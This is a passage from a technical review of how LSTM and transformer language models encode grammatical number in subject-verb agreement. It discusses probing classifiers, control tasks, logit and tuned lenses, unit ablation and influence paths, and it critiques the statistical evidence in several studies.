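With 50 sentences, a score of 17 correct (34%) is significantly below 50% at the usual 5% level, but 18 is not. With 100 sentences, the limit is 39. A single score slightly below 50% in the matrix could therefore easily be due to chance. The difference between 0.91 and 0.65 is too large to dismiss as chance, and it is an average over several sets of sentences. The lower accuracy at the first two steps matters more for locating the fault, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for it.

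Sorting sentences by outcome creates a separate problem, because selecting those with the wrong verb largely guarantees a low classifier score at step 5, the last word before the verb. The LSTM predicts the verb from the upper layer's hidden activation at that step, and the memory cell there represents number in much the same way. A classifier that predicts the verb's number from almost the same information will usually make the same prediction as the network. A high score would have been surprising, since it would have meant that the number was available and the network did not use it. The early difference, at the subject, is more informative because those states are further from the verb prediction.

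Even at the subject, though, sorting the sentences could produce a difference without any fault in how the network stores number. The Wikipedia collection has about 1.5 million sentences, too many to annotate by hand, so some will have the wrong noun marked as the subject. In others, the writer made an agreement mistake or used a plural verb after a noun such as "team". In such sentences, a network that gives the regular verb form is marked wrong, and from the first step on, so is a classifier that correctly reads the subject as singular.

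Such sentences would be concentrated in the error set. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 sentences are of this kind and the network's choice always conflicts with their label. If the network also makes a real error in 5% of the other 980, or 49 sentences, the error set contains 69 sentences, and 29% of them are not real errors. The set with the right verb contains none of these sentences. Reading 50 to 100 sentences from the error set would show how common the problem was, but the paper does not report such a check.

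### Correcting the state at the subject

If a badly stored number causes errors, repairing it should prevent some of them. Giulianelli and colleagues trained four classifiers, one each for the hidden activation and the memory cell of both layers. They ran the LSTM on the Gulordava sentences and stopped it just after the subject. There they adjusted the states so that the classifiers' answers moved towards the correct number, and then let the network read on as usual. For a linear classifier of the kind above, the adjustment is

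$$h' = h - \eta\,(p-y)\,w$$

where $y$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and $\eta$, the step size, was 0.5.

The step is larger the further the classifier is from the right answer. If the classifier gives a plural subject a 0.30 chance of being plural, the state moves by 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 times $w$. If the squared weights add up to 4, the total $w \cdot h + b$ rises by 1.4, from −0.85 to 0.55, and the estimated chance becomes 0.63. If the classifier started at 0.95 instead, the total would rise by only 0.1.

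After the adjustment, the correct verb scored higher in 85.4% of the ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of the nonsense ones, up from 70.7%. Errors therefore fell by a third in ordinary sentences and by a sixth in nonsense ones. These are net figures, so the adjustment may have fixed more sentences than that and introduced errors in a few that had been right.

The test set has only 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each. The rise from 78.1% to 85.4% is about three sentences, from 32 correct to 35. Even if the correction made no right answers wrong, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four (two-sided sign test, p = 0.25). The nonsense sentences are better evidence because the number correct rose from about 261 to 279 out of 369, but they all come from the same 41 originals.

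Grammatical number stayed easier to read at later words, and sometimes the improvement grew. The improvement also appeared in the gates, which the experimenters had not altered directly. Predictions for other words hardly changed. These results are therefore good evidence that the LSTM uses the information that the classifiers read, as Giulianelli and colleagues argue, but weaker evidence that the state at the subject caused the agreement errors.

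The paper's example, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", shows why. Before the correction, the network scored "suggests" at −5.753 and "suggest" at −5.698, so it slightly preferred the wrong verb, with an agreement margin of −0.055. (The paper calls these values perplexities, but they are negative, so they must be log probabilities.) After the correction, the scores were −5.691 and −6.436, for a margin of +0.745. Nearly all of the change came from "suggest" becoming less likely. No plural noun stands between the subject and the verb, so an attractor did not cause this error. The LSTM may have stored "estimate" as only weakly singular, or a general preference for the more frequent verb form may have decided a close choice. Pushing the state towards singular would repair the verb in either case.

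The correction also requires the experimenter to supply the subject's true number for every sentence. As noted earlier, such help can overcome an attractor even when the model stored the number normally. This is less likely to be the whole explanation here, because the step rule barely changes a state from which the classifier already predicts the right number confidently. The paper does not report how confident the classifiers were on the sentences that the correction fixed.

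The paper omits several useful control experiments. Pushing the states by the same amount in a random direction would show whether the improvement depends on number. Pushing them towards the wrong number should cause new errors. The most useful control for locating the fault would be to apply a push of equal size at each word in turn. If correcting the state at "to" or "cabinet" repaired as many verbs as correcting it at "keys", the repairs at "keys" would not show that the fault lies at the subject. Another useful control would be to apply a fixed push to error sentences in which the subject's number is clearly stored. If it repaired these as often as sentences in which the number is weakly stored, the push would not be working by fixing weak storage.

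Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, removed the need for a known answer. His networks adjusted their hidden activations during training and use, based on how surprising the next word was or how uncertain they were about their prediction. The improvement over an ordinary LSTM was minor. Ulmer measured word prediction in general, so his result does not contradict the gains in agreement, but it suggests that the correction would be hard to make into a practical repair unless someone supplies the right number.

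### Readable number behind wrong answers in Basque

A study of Basque from the same year found that a network can make errors even when its states hold much of the information it needs. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, chose Basque because its verbs agree with up to three noun phrases, roughly the subject, the object and the indirect object. A suffix on each noun phrase marks both its number and its case (its role in the sentence). The researchers removed these suffixes from Wikipedia sentences, left the verbs unchanged and trained an LSTM to restore the suffixes.

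This network had one layer of 150 units and read each sentence in both directions, so its state at a noun could reflect a verb that came later. It was also trained directly on suffixes, whereas Gulordava's model was trained only to predict the next word. Its mistakes are wrong suffixes, not agreement errors in the sense used so far.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained classifiers with two hidden layers to read number and case from the network's state at each noun. When the network had restored the right suffix, the classifiers read number with 95.0% accuracy and case with 93.5%. When it had chosen the wrong suffix, they still reached 74.7% for number and 69.7% for case. The paper concludes that the state largely encodes the required information even when the prediction is wrong. This would mean that the network makes these mistakes because it fails to use the information.

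The 74.7% is hard to interpret. Among the words with the right suffix, always guessing the more common number would score 67.3%, but the paper gives no such baseline for the words with the wrong suffix. If it were the same, the classifier would gain only about seven points over guessing. A wrong suffix can also have the right number. A network that writes *-ek* (ergative plural) in place of *-ei* (dative plural) gets the case wrong but the number right, so it is no surprise that number is readable there.

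The two studies also trained their classifiers on different material. Giulianelli and colleagues trained on sentences unsorted by outcome and tested on errors, whereas the Basque classifiers for wrong suffixes were trained on the errors. If every error state held the opposite of the right number, a classifier trained on correct sentences would score 0%, while one trained on the errors would learn the reversal and score 100%. A reversed number would therefore look like missing information in the first study and available information in the second.

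Another experiment in the Basque paper avoids this difficulty by training one classifier on all words and separating them by whether the network chose the right suffix only for the test. The classifier predicted whether the verb closest to a word was the one it belonged with. In sentences containing *da* ("is"), a linear classifier was right 70.2% of the time where the network had chosen the right suffix and 56.2% where it had not. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.4% over all the words. A classifier with a hidden layer scored 75.6% and 69.3%. The pattern was the same for the other two verb forms compared, the past-tense *zen* and *ziren*. Across the three forms, accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower for the linear classifier where the suffix was wrong, but only 4 to 6 points lower for the classifier with a hidden layer. How much information the network seems to lack when it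 makes a mistake therefore depends on the classifier.

### When the classifier does the work

The more powerful classifier may have found information that the linear one could not extract, or it may have inferred the answer from other information in the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019) discuss this general problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. High accuracy might mean that the network represents a property, or that the classifier has learned the task itself. With enough training data, a sufficiently powerful classifier can learn any task from a state that preserves the input.

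They propose training the same kind of classifier on a second, meaningless task. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Since the tags follow no rule, the classifier can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the classifier's selectivity:

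$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear classifier on the first layer of ELMo, a network built from LSTMs that read in both directions, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A classifier with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because it could memorise nearly any labelling, its high score on real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags.

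Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with both tasks. The same could happen with number, because a classifier at the subject might memorise which nouns are plural.

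*Under the Hood* appeared a year before control tasks did and has nothing equivalent. A control for it would randomly label each subject noun singular or plural and attach that label to every state in the noun's sentences. A classifier might learn these labels easily at "keys", but at "over" and "there" it could do so only if the state still identified the earlier noun, so memorising is probably less of a problem at the later steps. Memorising could more easily explain the lower accuracy at the subject in error sentences. If those sentences contain rarer nouns, a classifier that relied on memorising would do worse on them even if the LSTM stored their number correctly.

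*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success with random labels must come from the classifier alone. Its own method, which prompts a language model for the answer, scored 74.48% on a random-tag task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption. If it were true, the classifier should succeed with any representations. A state that identifies each word clearly makes random labels easier to learn, so the control score partly reflects the network too.

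Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, presents selectivity as the standard check on whether a high score reflects the network or the classifier's capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a problem much like that of the LSTM errors. Its classifiers predict whether patching a hidden state into a transformer will lead it to recover the right answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a classifier could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the success and failure labels among states at the same position. The real classifiers beat this control in all 50 cases, with an area under the curve that was higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. A classifier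 trained to predict agreement errors from an LSTM's states would need a similar control, or it might only learn to detect sentences with an attractor.

Even a highly selective classifier may detect information about grammatical number that the network does not use. The evidence that the LSTM uses this information comes from the correction experiment.

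## Reading grammatical number from a transformer layer by layer

Transformers give researchers many more places to look for grammatical number than LSTMs do. For "The keys to the cabinet", a 12-layer transformer produces a starting vector and 12 updated versions of it for each of the five words, or 65 vectors in all. Researchers can train a separate probe on each vector, so they have to specify both the word and the layer when they report a result about number. If probes find the plural at "keys" in every layer but at "cabinet" only from layer 7 on, attention has carried the plural information to "cabinet" by layer 7.

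A researcher can also read grammatical number from an earlier layer without a probe. The model's output weights normally act only on the final state, but the researcher can apply them to an earlier state and see which verb form scores higher.

### Applying the output layer early

This technique is called the logit lens, and a writer using the name nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. If $x^\ell$ is the state at the last word after layer $\ell$, the lens gives an agreement margin for that layer:

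$$m_\ell = \mathrm{LN}(x^\ell) \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{incorrect}})$$

LN is the model's final rescaling step, and $u$ stands for the output weights of each verb form. After the last layer, $m_\ell$ is the ordinary agreement margin. At earlier layers, it is the margin the model would have if the remaining layers added nothing.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption often fails. Later layers may add something substantial to every state, and the lens leaves it out. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the last word the model had read. This is a problem for studying agreement because the last word before the verb is often the attractor. An early preference for "is" after "cabinet" might only reflect the singular noun at that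 position.

The logit lens is also biased towards some words in every context. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability it gives each word with the average in the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. If a layer's bias favours "is" over "are", the lens may give "is" the higher probability at that layer whatever the subject.

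The tuned lens, which the same paper introduces, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell\, x + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's encoding into the one the output weights use, and $b_\ell$ approximates the average contribution of the skipped layers. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. A correction trained on one layer usually also worked on neighbouring layers, though it performed slightly worse there. In Pythia-12B, performance dropped more between layers whose states had less similar statistics. Applying a correction to other layers is similar to testing an LSTM classifier at time steps it was not trained on.

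The tuned lens could place an agreement error at too early a layer, because it learns to predict the model's final output whether that output is right or wrong. For example, if a singular noun at the last position often leads to a final "is", the tuned lens can learn this association and favour "is" at layer 6, even if the model's own components don't make "is" the favoured verb until layer 10. Belrose and colleagues did find that the directions with most influence on the tuned lens tended to influence the model's output too, but they tested this on general text, not on verb number.

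### A lead that disappears

In an invented example, a 12-layer model reads both sentences of a minimal pair. A lens gives the log odds of "are" against "is" at the word "cabinet". The last row repeats the invented error from the start of this report.

| Layer | "The keys to the cabinet" | "The key to the cabinet" | Midpoint | Effect of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.10 | −1.05 | 0.05 |
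| 8 | +0.40 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 12 | −0.51 | −2.30 | −1.41 | 0.90 |

After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct "are" leads at layer 8, but "is" has overtaken it by layer 12. Comparing the two sentences shows that the upper layers kept the plural. The effect of the subject, measured as half the difference between the sentences, grew from 0.60 to 0.90. The plural was outweighed because the lean towards "is" that both sentences share grew more, from 0.20 to 1.41.

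If the final values had been −0.51 and −0.71, the first sentence would show the same crossing, but the subject's effect would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.10. That drop would suggest that the upper layers removed the subject's grammatical number or stopped it from affecting the verb. A crossing in one sentence is not enough to distinguish these cases.

The crossing does show that, by this lens, stopping at layer 8 would have given the right verb, so layers 9 to 12 are the place to look for whatever reversed the preference. But this assumes the lens is unbiased. If it adds 0.5 in favour of "are" to every reading at layer 8, the true value is −0.10 and the correct form never led. A constant bias like this shifts the midpoint but cancels out of the subject's effect, which is another reason to run both sentences.

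A hidden state may also contain the subject's number before a lens shows a lead for the correct verb form. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that, in the model it examined, attention in layer 13 brings the subject's number to the last position, where MLPs in that layer and above act on it. Between those two steps, the number may be present in a form that a probe could detect but a lens could not, because a lens relies on the model's output weights.

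No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied either lens to agreement errors. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) addresses a closely related question by measuring how much the attention in each layer of GPT-2 adds to the difference between the right and wrong verb forms. In both the smallest and the largest GPT-2, the additions grew towards the last layers. The paper covers agreement in general and does not analyze errors separately. Its results suggest that any lead in the middle layers of GPT-2 would be small compared with what the last layers add.

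### When BERT connects the subject to the verb

*Derivational Probing* (2025) does compare successes with failures, in BERT. It tracks the grammatical link between subject and verb, which a model could represent without representing number. Its main tool is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes the distance between two words' vectors match the number of links between the words in a dependency tree, a diagram that connects each word to the one it depends on:

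$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert$$

In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "keys" is one link from "are", while "cabinet" is three links away, through "to" and "keys". A successful probe therefore places "keys" closer than "cabinet" to the verb, even though "cabinet" is next to it in the sentence. An algorithm joins the words into a tree using the shortest distances, and the score $S$ is the share of correct links.

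The study trained such a probe for each layer, on a weighted average of the states up to that layer. It summarised the scores as an "expected layer", which weights each layer by how much it improved the score:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\bigl(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\bigr)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \bigl(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\bigr)}$$

If the score is 0.50 before the first layer, 0.70 after layer 1 and 0.80 from layer 2 onwards, the expected layer is (1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10)/0.30 = 1.33. On ordinary Wikipedia sentences, links within phrases had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents, in both BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-large (24 layers).

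The study tested agreement on 1,000 sentence pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes". BERT-base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. The main verb's links had formed earlier than usual when BERT-base failed, and later than usual when BERT-large failed. The paper charts the average differences but doesn't state their size. In its examples from BERT-large, the subject moved close to the verb around layer 5 in a successful sentence and around layer 12 in a failed one. The paper proposes a best range of layers for connecting subject and verb, and suggests that connecting them too early or too late can cause agreement errors.

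The evidence for this is thin. BERT-base failed on 16 sentences and BERT-large on 17. Apart from punctuation, the main verb in each of these sentences has two links, one to the subject and one to the object. The 16 failures provide about 32 links per layer, so a single link changes the score by three percentage points. The chart's error bars show how much the result varied when the researchers retrained the probe, not how much it would vary with other sentences. Even if failures had no real connection with timing, the two models would show differences in opposite directions about half the time.

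The difference in timing between the failed and successful examples could also come from the number of the second noun. The failed sentence for BERT-base is "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", and the one for BERT-large is "The senators behind the architects avoid spicy dishes". Both nouns are plural in each, so neither sentence has an attractor that could have caused the failure. The two successful examples, "The authors beside the chef" and "The customers near the guard", do contain attractors. The paper does not say how many of the other failures had attractors, so its results cannot show whether timing is related to attraction.

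Some of the failures may also not be agreement errors. The study scored whole sentences by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities BERT gave the hidden words. An ungrammatical sentence can score higher because "avoids" makes some other word more probable, even if BERT prefers "avoid" when the verb is hidden. The probe also uses hidden states from a run in which the verb is visible, whereas BERT predicts the verb in a separate run with it hidden.

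The finding is best treated as a hypothesis to test on a larger set of failures, sorted by whether each of the two nouns is singular or plural. It may not extend to left-to-right models. In GPT-2, the same study found similar expected layers for links within phrases and for the main verb's links, and it did not compare GPT-2's successes with its failures.

### An agreement probe in every layer during training

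Layer-by-layer probes can also show when a model learns to represent number. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on all 24 layers of Pythia-410M at 19 points during its training. They used sentences from Linzen and colleagues' collection, each with one to four attractors. The probe read the last word before the verb and predicted the verb's number. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues measured the probe's selectivity using a control probe trained on random labels for that word.

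On a weighted average over the layers, selectivity rose fastest at about step 297 of training. The model's choice of verb improved later, with accuracy on the agreement pairs of BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs, rising fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the model represented number for some time before using it to choose verbs, so its errors in that period would be failures to use number it already represented.

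But the probe may at first have been reading the wrong noun. Wang and colleagues note that a classifier given only the identity of the last word before the verb is right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer. This is probably because every sentence contains an attractor. If the last word is a singular noun, the subject is likely to be plural, so a probe can do well by reading the attractor's number and reversing it. The early rise fits this explanation, since Michaelov and Arnett found that Pythia models became sensitive to the noun just before the verb between training steps 128 and 512. The control probe does not remove this problem, because the last word in these sentences does help predict the answer.

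After about 1,000 steps, the real probe reached 93% accuracy, making less than half as many mistakes as the last-word classifier. By then the states must have contained information about the sentence beyond its last word, most likely the subject's number. The model's choice of verbs began improving fastest at about the same time, so the delay between representing the subject's number and using it may be much shorter than the headline figures suggest.

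The study's main interest is in what drives this learning. For each state, the researchers computed the gradient $g$ of the training loss, which shows how changing the state would change the model's prediction error. They then measured the share of the squared gradient that lies along the probe's direction $u$:

$$\pi = \frac{\sum (u \cdot g)^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2}$$

Here $u$ has length 1. "Concept Energy" is the base-2 logarithm of this share for the real probe minus that for the control probe. A value of 1 means the loss is twice as sensitive, by this measure, to the number direction as to the control direction. For agreement, the first clear peak came at about step 357, too close to the rise in probe accuracy to tell which came first. Wang and colleagues warn against taking Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. They also do not separate sentences the model gets right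 from those it gets wrong, so the study concerns how agreement develops rather than where individual errors begin.

### How number spreads to other words

Information about the subject's number spreads to the hidden states of other words. *Spying on your neighbors* (Klafka and Ettinger, 2020) tested this with five-word sentences such as "The lawyers betrayed the judge". The verbs were in the past tense, which has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so only the subject itself showed its number. The study trained classifiers on the final layer of BERT, the first GPT and the LSTM-based ELMo. In GPT, they recovered the subject's number almost perfectly at the subject and at every later word, though accuracy declined slightly with distance. Before the subject, they did no better than chance, as expected, because a left-to-right model has not yet processed the subject at that point.

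GPT's state at the second noun revealed more about the subject than about the second noun. If this also holds for an attractor before the verb, the last-layer state at "cabinet" could encode the plural number of "keys" more clearly than the singular number of "cabinet". Klafka and Ettinger also lengthened the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". Number remained easy to recover from both transformers but became noticeably harder to recover from ELMo at the last noun. Klafka and Ettinger did not study agreement errors, and their sentences gave the models no opportunity to make them.

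Results for French agreement are less uniform. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, tested a 16-layer, left-to-right transformer on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, and it predicted the right verb form in 98.9% of them. Linear probes on the last layer predicted the verb's number with an average accuracy of 59.5% at words before the subject, 93.0% between subject and verb, and 78.1% after the verb. The subject's number could be decoded at most of the words before the verb, but less reliably after it. Klafka and Ettinger found no such drop after the verb, perhaps because their sentences were short and their classifiers more powerful.

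The same three researchers compared right and wrong predictions on another kind of French agreement. In "les amis que j'ai rencontrés" ("the friends that I have met"), the participle "rencontrés" is plural because its object, "amis", is plural and comes first. Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?*, tested a transformer on about 68,500 such sentences. It chose the right participle in 93.5% of them, which leaves roughly 4,450 errors, far more than the 50 to 100 in each of the LSTM test sets. Linear probes predicted the participle's number with these average accuracies:

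| Words probed | Participle right | Participle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the noun | 60.2% | 51.6% |
| From the noun up to the participle | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| After the participle | 72.2% | 62.1% |

Even when the transformer chose the wrong form, the probes usually found the right number in the words leading up to it. The drop in accuracy was less than half that in the upper layer of the LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues studied. The French result is evidence against the idea that errors typically happen because the number has disappeared from all the words between the noun and the participle. It fits better with the number being outweighed, unused, or lost only at the very end.

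The average cannot separate those possibilities. It includes the noun itself, whose ending usually shows its number, and the word just before the participle, usually a form of "avoir" ("have"), where the model makes its prediction. The paper gives no separate accuracy for that word in the error sentences. Scores on the words before the noun are also 8.6 points lower for errors. Most of those words precede any sign of the noun's number, so the error set probably contains a different mix of singular and plural, which may also explain some of the 10.7-point drop between noun and participle. The error set may also include mislabelled sentences, as in the LSTM study, because a program annotated them. Number may therefore be easier to read in the real errors than 83.9% suggests.

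Li and colleagues then tested which words supply the grammatical number. They blocked attention to chosen words when the model computed the state from which it predicts the participle, and left all other attention unchanged. In the 1,195 sentences with two attractors, the model's accuracy was 71.4% without blocking. Blocking the noun reduced it to 47.0%, blocking "que" ("that") to 36.4%, and blocking both to 27.2%. When they blocked everything between the noun and the participle except "que" and the auxiliary, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

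The word "que" has the same form in singular and plural, so any number information it supplies must have come from other words. English models may use a similar route, since *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* found that "that" and the verb after it receive information from the subject in the middle layers. When both "que" and the noun were blocked, the French model did much worse than chance, as expected if the attractors then determined its choice.

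The route through "que" may also cause errors. In a phrase like "magasin d'habits qu'ils ont vu" ("clothes shop that they have seen"), the plural "habits" comes between the singular "magasin" and "que", so it can affect what "que" passes on. In a left-to-right transformer, the number could therefore be right at the noun but already wrong at "que", several words before the participle. Li and colleagues probed each position in 1,940 sentences of this pattern and could read the noun's number almost perfectly at both "que" and the attractor. But the model chose the right form in most of these sentences, so the overall scores could be high even if the number was wrong at "que" in the sentences where it chose the wrong form.

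## Single units and paths that carry number in an LSTM

A probe combines evidence from a whole hidden state, so its results don't show whether an LSTM keeps number in two units or in two hundred. To find the units that carry number, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues took Gulordava's network, which Giulianelli and colleagues had probed, and switched off its 1,300 units one at a time. Later studies analyzed the same network's predictions, either by following a noun's influence along every route to the verb or by dividing each prediction among the words of the sentence. These methods reveal more about errors than switching units off, which mainly shows how the network gets agreement right. They suggest that the attractor often outweighs a subject whose number the network still holds.

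### Switching off one unit at a time

To ablate a unit, Lakretz and colleagues fixed its activation at zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. A drop in accuracy means that the network depends on that unit. They used templates to generate 600 test sentences for each condition, ranging from "the boy greets the guy" to "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy".

Only two units, both in the upper layer, consistently brought accuracy down to about chance when an attractor came before the verb. Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones:

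| Example | Unit removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 988 | 98.7% | 82.0% |
| The boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| The boys near Pat greet | 776 | 68.9% | 39.9% |
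| The boys near the cars greet | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 776 | 99.3% | 79.2% |

Removing either unit lowered accuracy by less than ten points in every other condition, including all those with nothing, or only one or two adverbs, between subject and verb. On Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

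These results identify units that correct agreement depends on. They do not explain the network's own errors, because it gets 12.8% of sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" wrong even with both units intact.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues checked whether other networks develop such units. They trained 19 more Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights, ranked the units in each by their individual effect, and removed the top ones together. Removing two units lowered average accuracy to chance for plural subjects with a singular attractor. Counting Gulordava's Italian network, 19 of the 20 had units that stored number across the attractor in the same way. In seven of them, a single unit coded both numbers, using positive values for one and negative values for the other.

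### How a number unit gets past an attractor

The number units survive an attractor because their gates open at the subject and then close. The values below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues found in unit 988, which codes a singular subject as negative:

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | New content | Memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
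| near | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | +0.8 | −1.0 |

At "boy", the forget gate clears the cell's previous value and the input gate lets the singular in. The forget gate then preserves the singular, while the closed input gate keeps "cars" out. In the actual network, the input gate also stays slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

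Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit passes on tanh(−1.0) = −0.76. If its output weight is −2 for "greets" and +2 for "greet", it raises the log odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 3.0. The real unit's weights to singular and plural verbs also form two separate groups with the appropriate signs. When the subject is plural, the input gate of unit 988 stays shut and unit 776 stores the number instead.

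The gates need a signal that the subject's verb has not yet appeared. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict from the network's activations how many phrases were open at each word, then examined the units with the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its unusually strong connections to both number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

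Removing all the syntax units together lowered accuracy on most sentences with attractors more than removing random groups of the same size did. Removing unit 1150 alone did not have the same effect as removing a number unit, so the gates probably take their signal from other units as well.

If unit 1150 switched off too early, "cars" could overwrite the singular, and the subject's number would be lost in this report's sense. But Lakretz and colleagues observed that the number units almost always carried the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb. This is the paper's most direct evidence about errors, though they give no count.

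### Units that follow the last noun

The network hardly needed the two number units for sentences with no attractor, so it had to hold number somewhere else too. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on all the other units at the subject and tested it at later words, using only sentences with an attractor. The classifier still worked at the second "the", but at the attractor its area under the curve fell to zero, meaning that it ranked every pair of singular and plural sentences in the wrong order. The network still chose the right verb later in about nine out of ten of these sentences.

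The paper traces part of this to ten "short-range" units in the upper layer, which also have separate output weights for singular and plural verbs. Each unit encodes the subject's number until another noun appears, then switches to that noun's number. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten units did.

At the verb, the long-range units therefore favour the subject's number, while the short-range units favour the attractor's. This predicts errors in which the verb agrees with the last noun, and more of them when no long-range unit is free, as in the nested clauses described earlier.

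In the ablation table, the intact network made fewer errors when "kindly" was added after the attractor, even though the adverb moved the subject further from the verb. The error rate fell from 12.8% to 8.8% for singular subjects and from 8.0% to 0.8% for plural ones. A possible explanation is that the short-range signal fades at the adverb while the long-range signal persists. Lakretz and colleagues did not test this, and they left the interaction between the two kinds of unit to future work.

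### Following a noun's influence to the verb

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) measured how much each noun's number contributes to the model's choice of verb form, and through which paths in the LSTM. They start from a number-neutral vector halfway between the noun's singular and plural word vectors. The contribution of the noun's number is the change in the agreement margin, $m(e) - m(e_0)$, where $e$ is the noun's real vector and $e_0$ is the neutral one.

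One can calculate this change from gradients, which give the effect of a tiny change in one part of the network on another. By the chain rule, the gradient from noun to verb is a sum over all the routes between them, and each route contributes the product of the gradients along its links:

$$m(e) - m(e_0) = \sum_{\text{routes } P} (e - e_0) \cdot \overline{\prod_{(a \to b) \in P} \frac{\partial b}{\partial a}}$$

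The bar denotes an average over points on the line from $e_0$ to $e$. As an invented example, a path with gradients of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 passes on 0.72 of a change, while one with gradients of 0.3, 0.2 and 1.0 passes on 0.06.

There are 16 routes when the verb comes right after the subject, 6,946 across a phrase like "near the car", and 41,561 with an adverb added. In every condition, the kind of route that carried the most signal runs through the lower layer's memory cell into the upper layer's, then along the upper cell from word to word until the verb. Within that cell, the two units that ablation had identified contributed the most.

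This path carried more than any other, but usually only a small part of the total. Its share of all the positive contributions was 47% for singular subjects right next to the verb and 33% for plural ones. The shares fell to 10% and 5% across a prepositional phrase, and to 7% and 3% with an adverb. These figures understate the path's importance somewhat, because negative contributions on other routes cancel some of the positive ones. Still, when Lu and colleagues kept the subject's main path and froze the rest of the network at average values, accuracy across a prepositional phrase was 70%, compared with 87% for the whole network. The other routes therefore matter, although they call the overall contribution of those routes insignificant.

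### Zero is not a neutral state

In Lu and colleagues' analysis, both number units contributed for singular and plural subjects alike, including when the verb came right after the subject. This contradicts the labels "singular unit", "plural unit" and "long-range unit". Lu and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from the assumption, in ablation, that zero represents no number.

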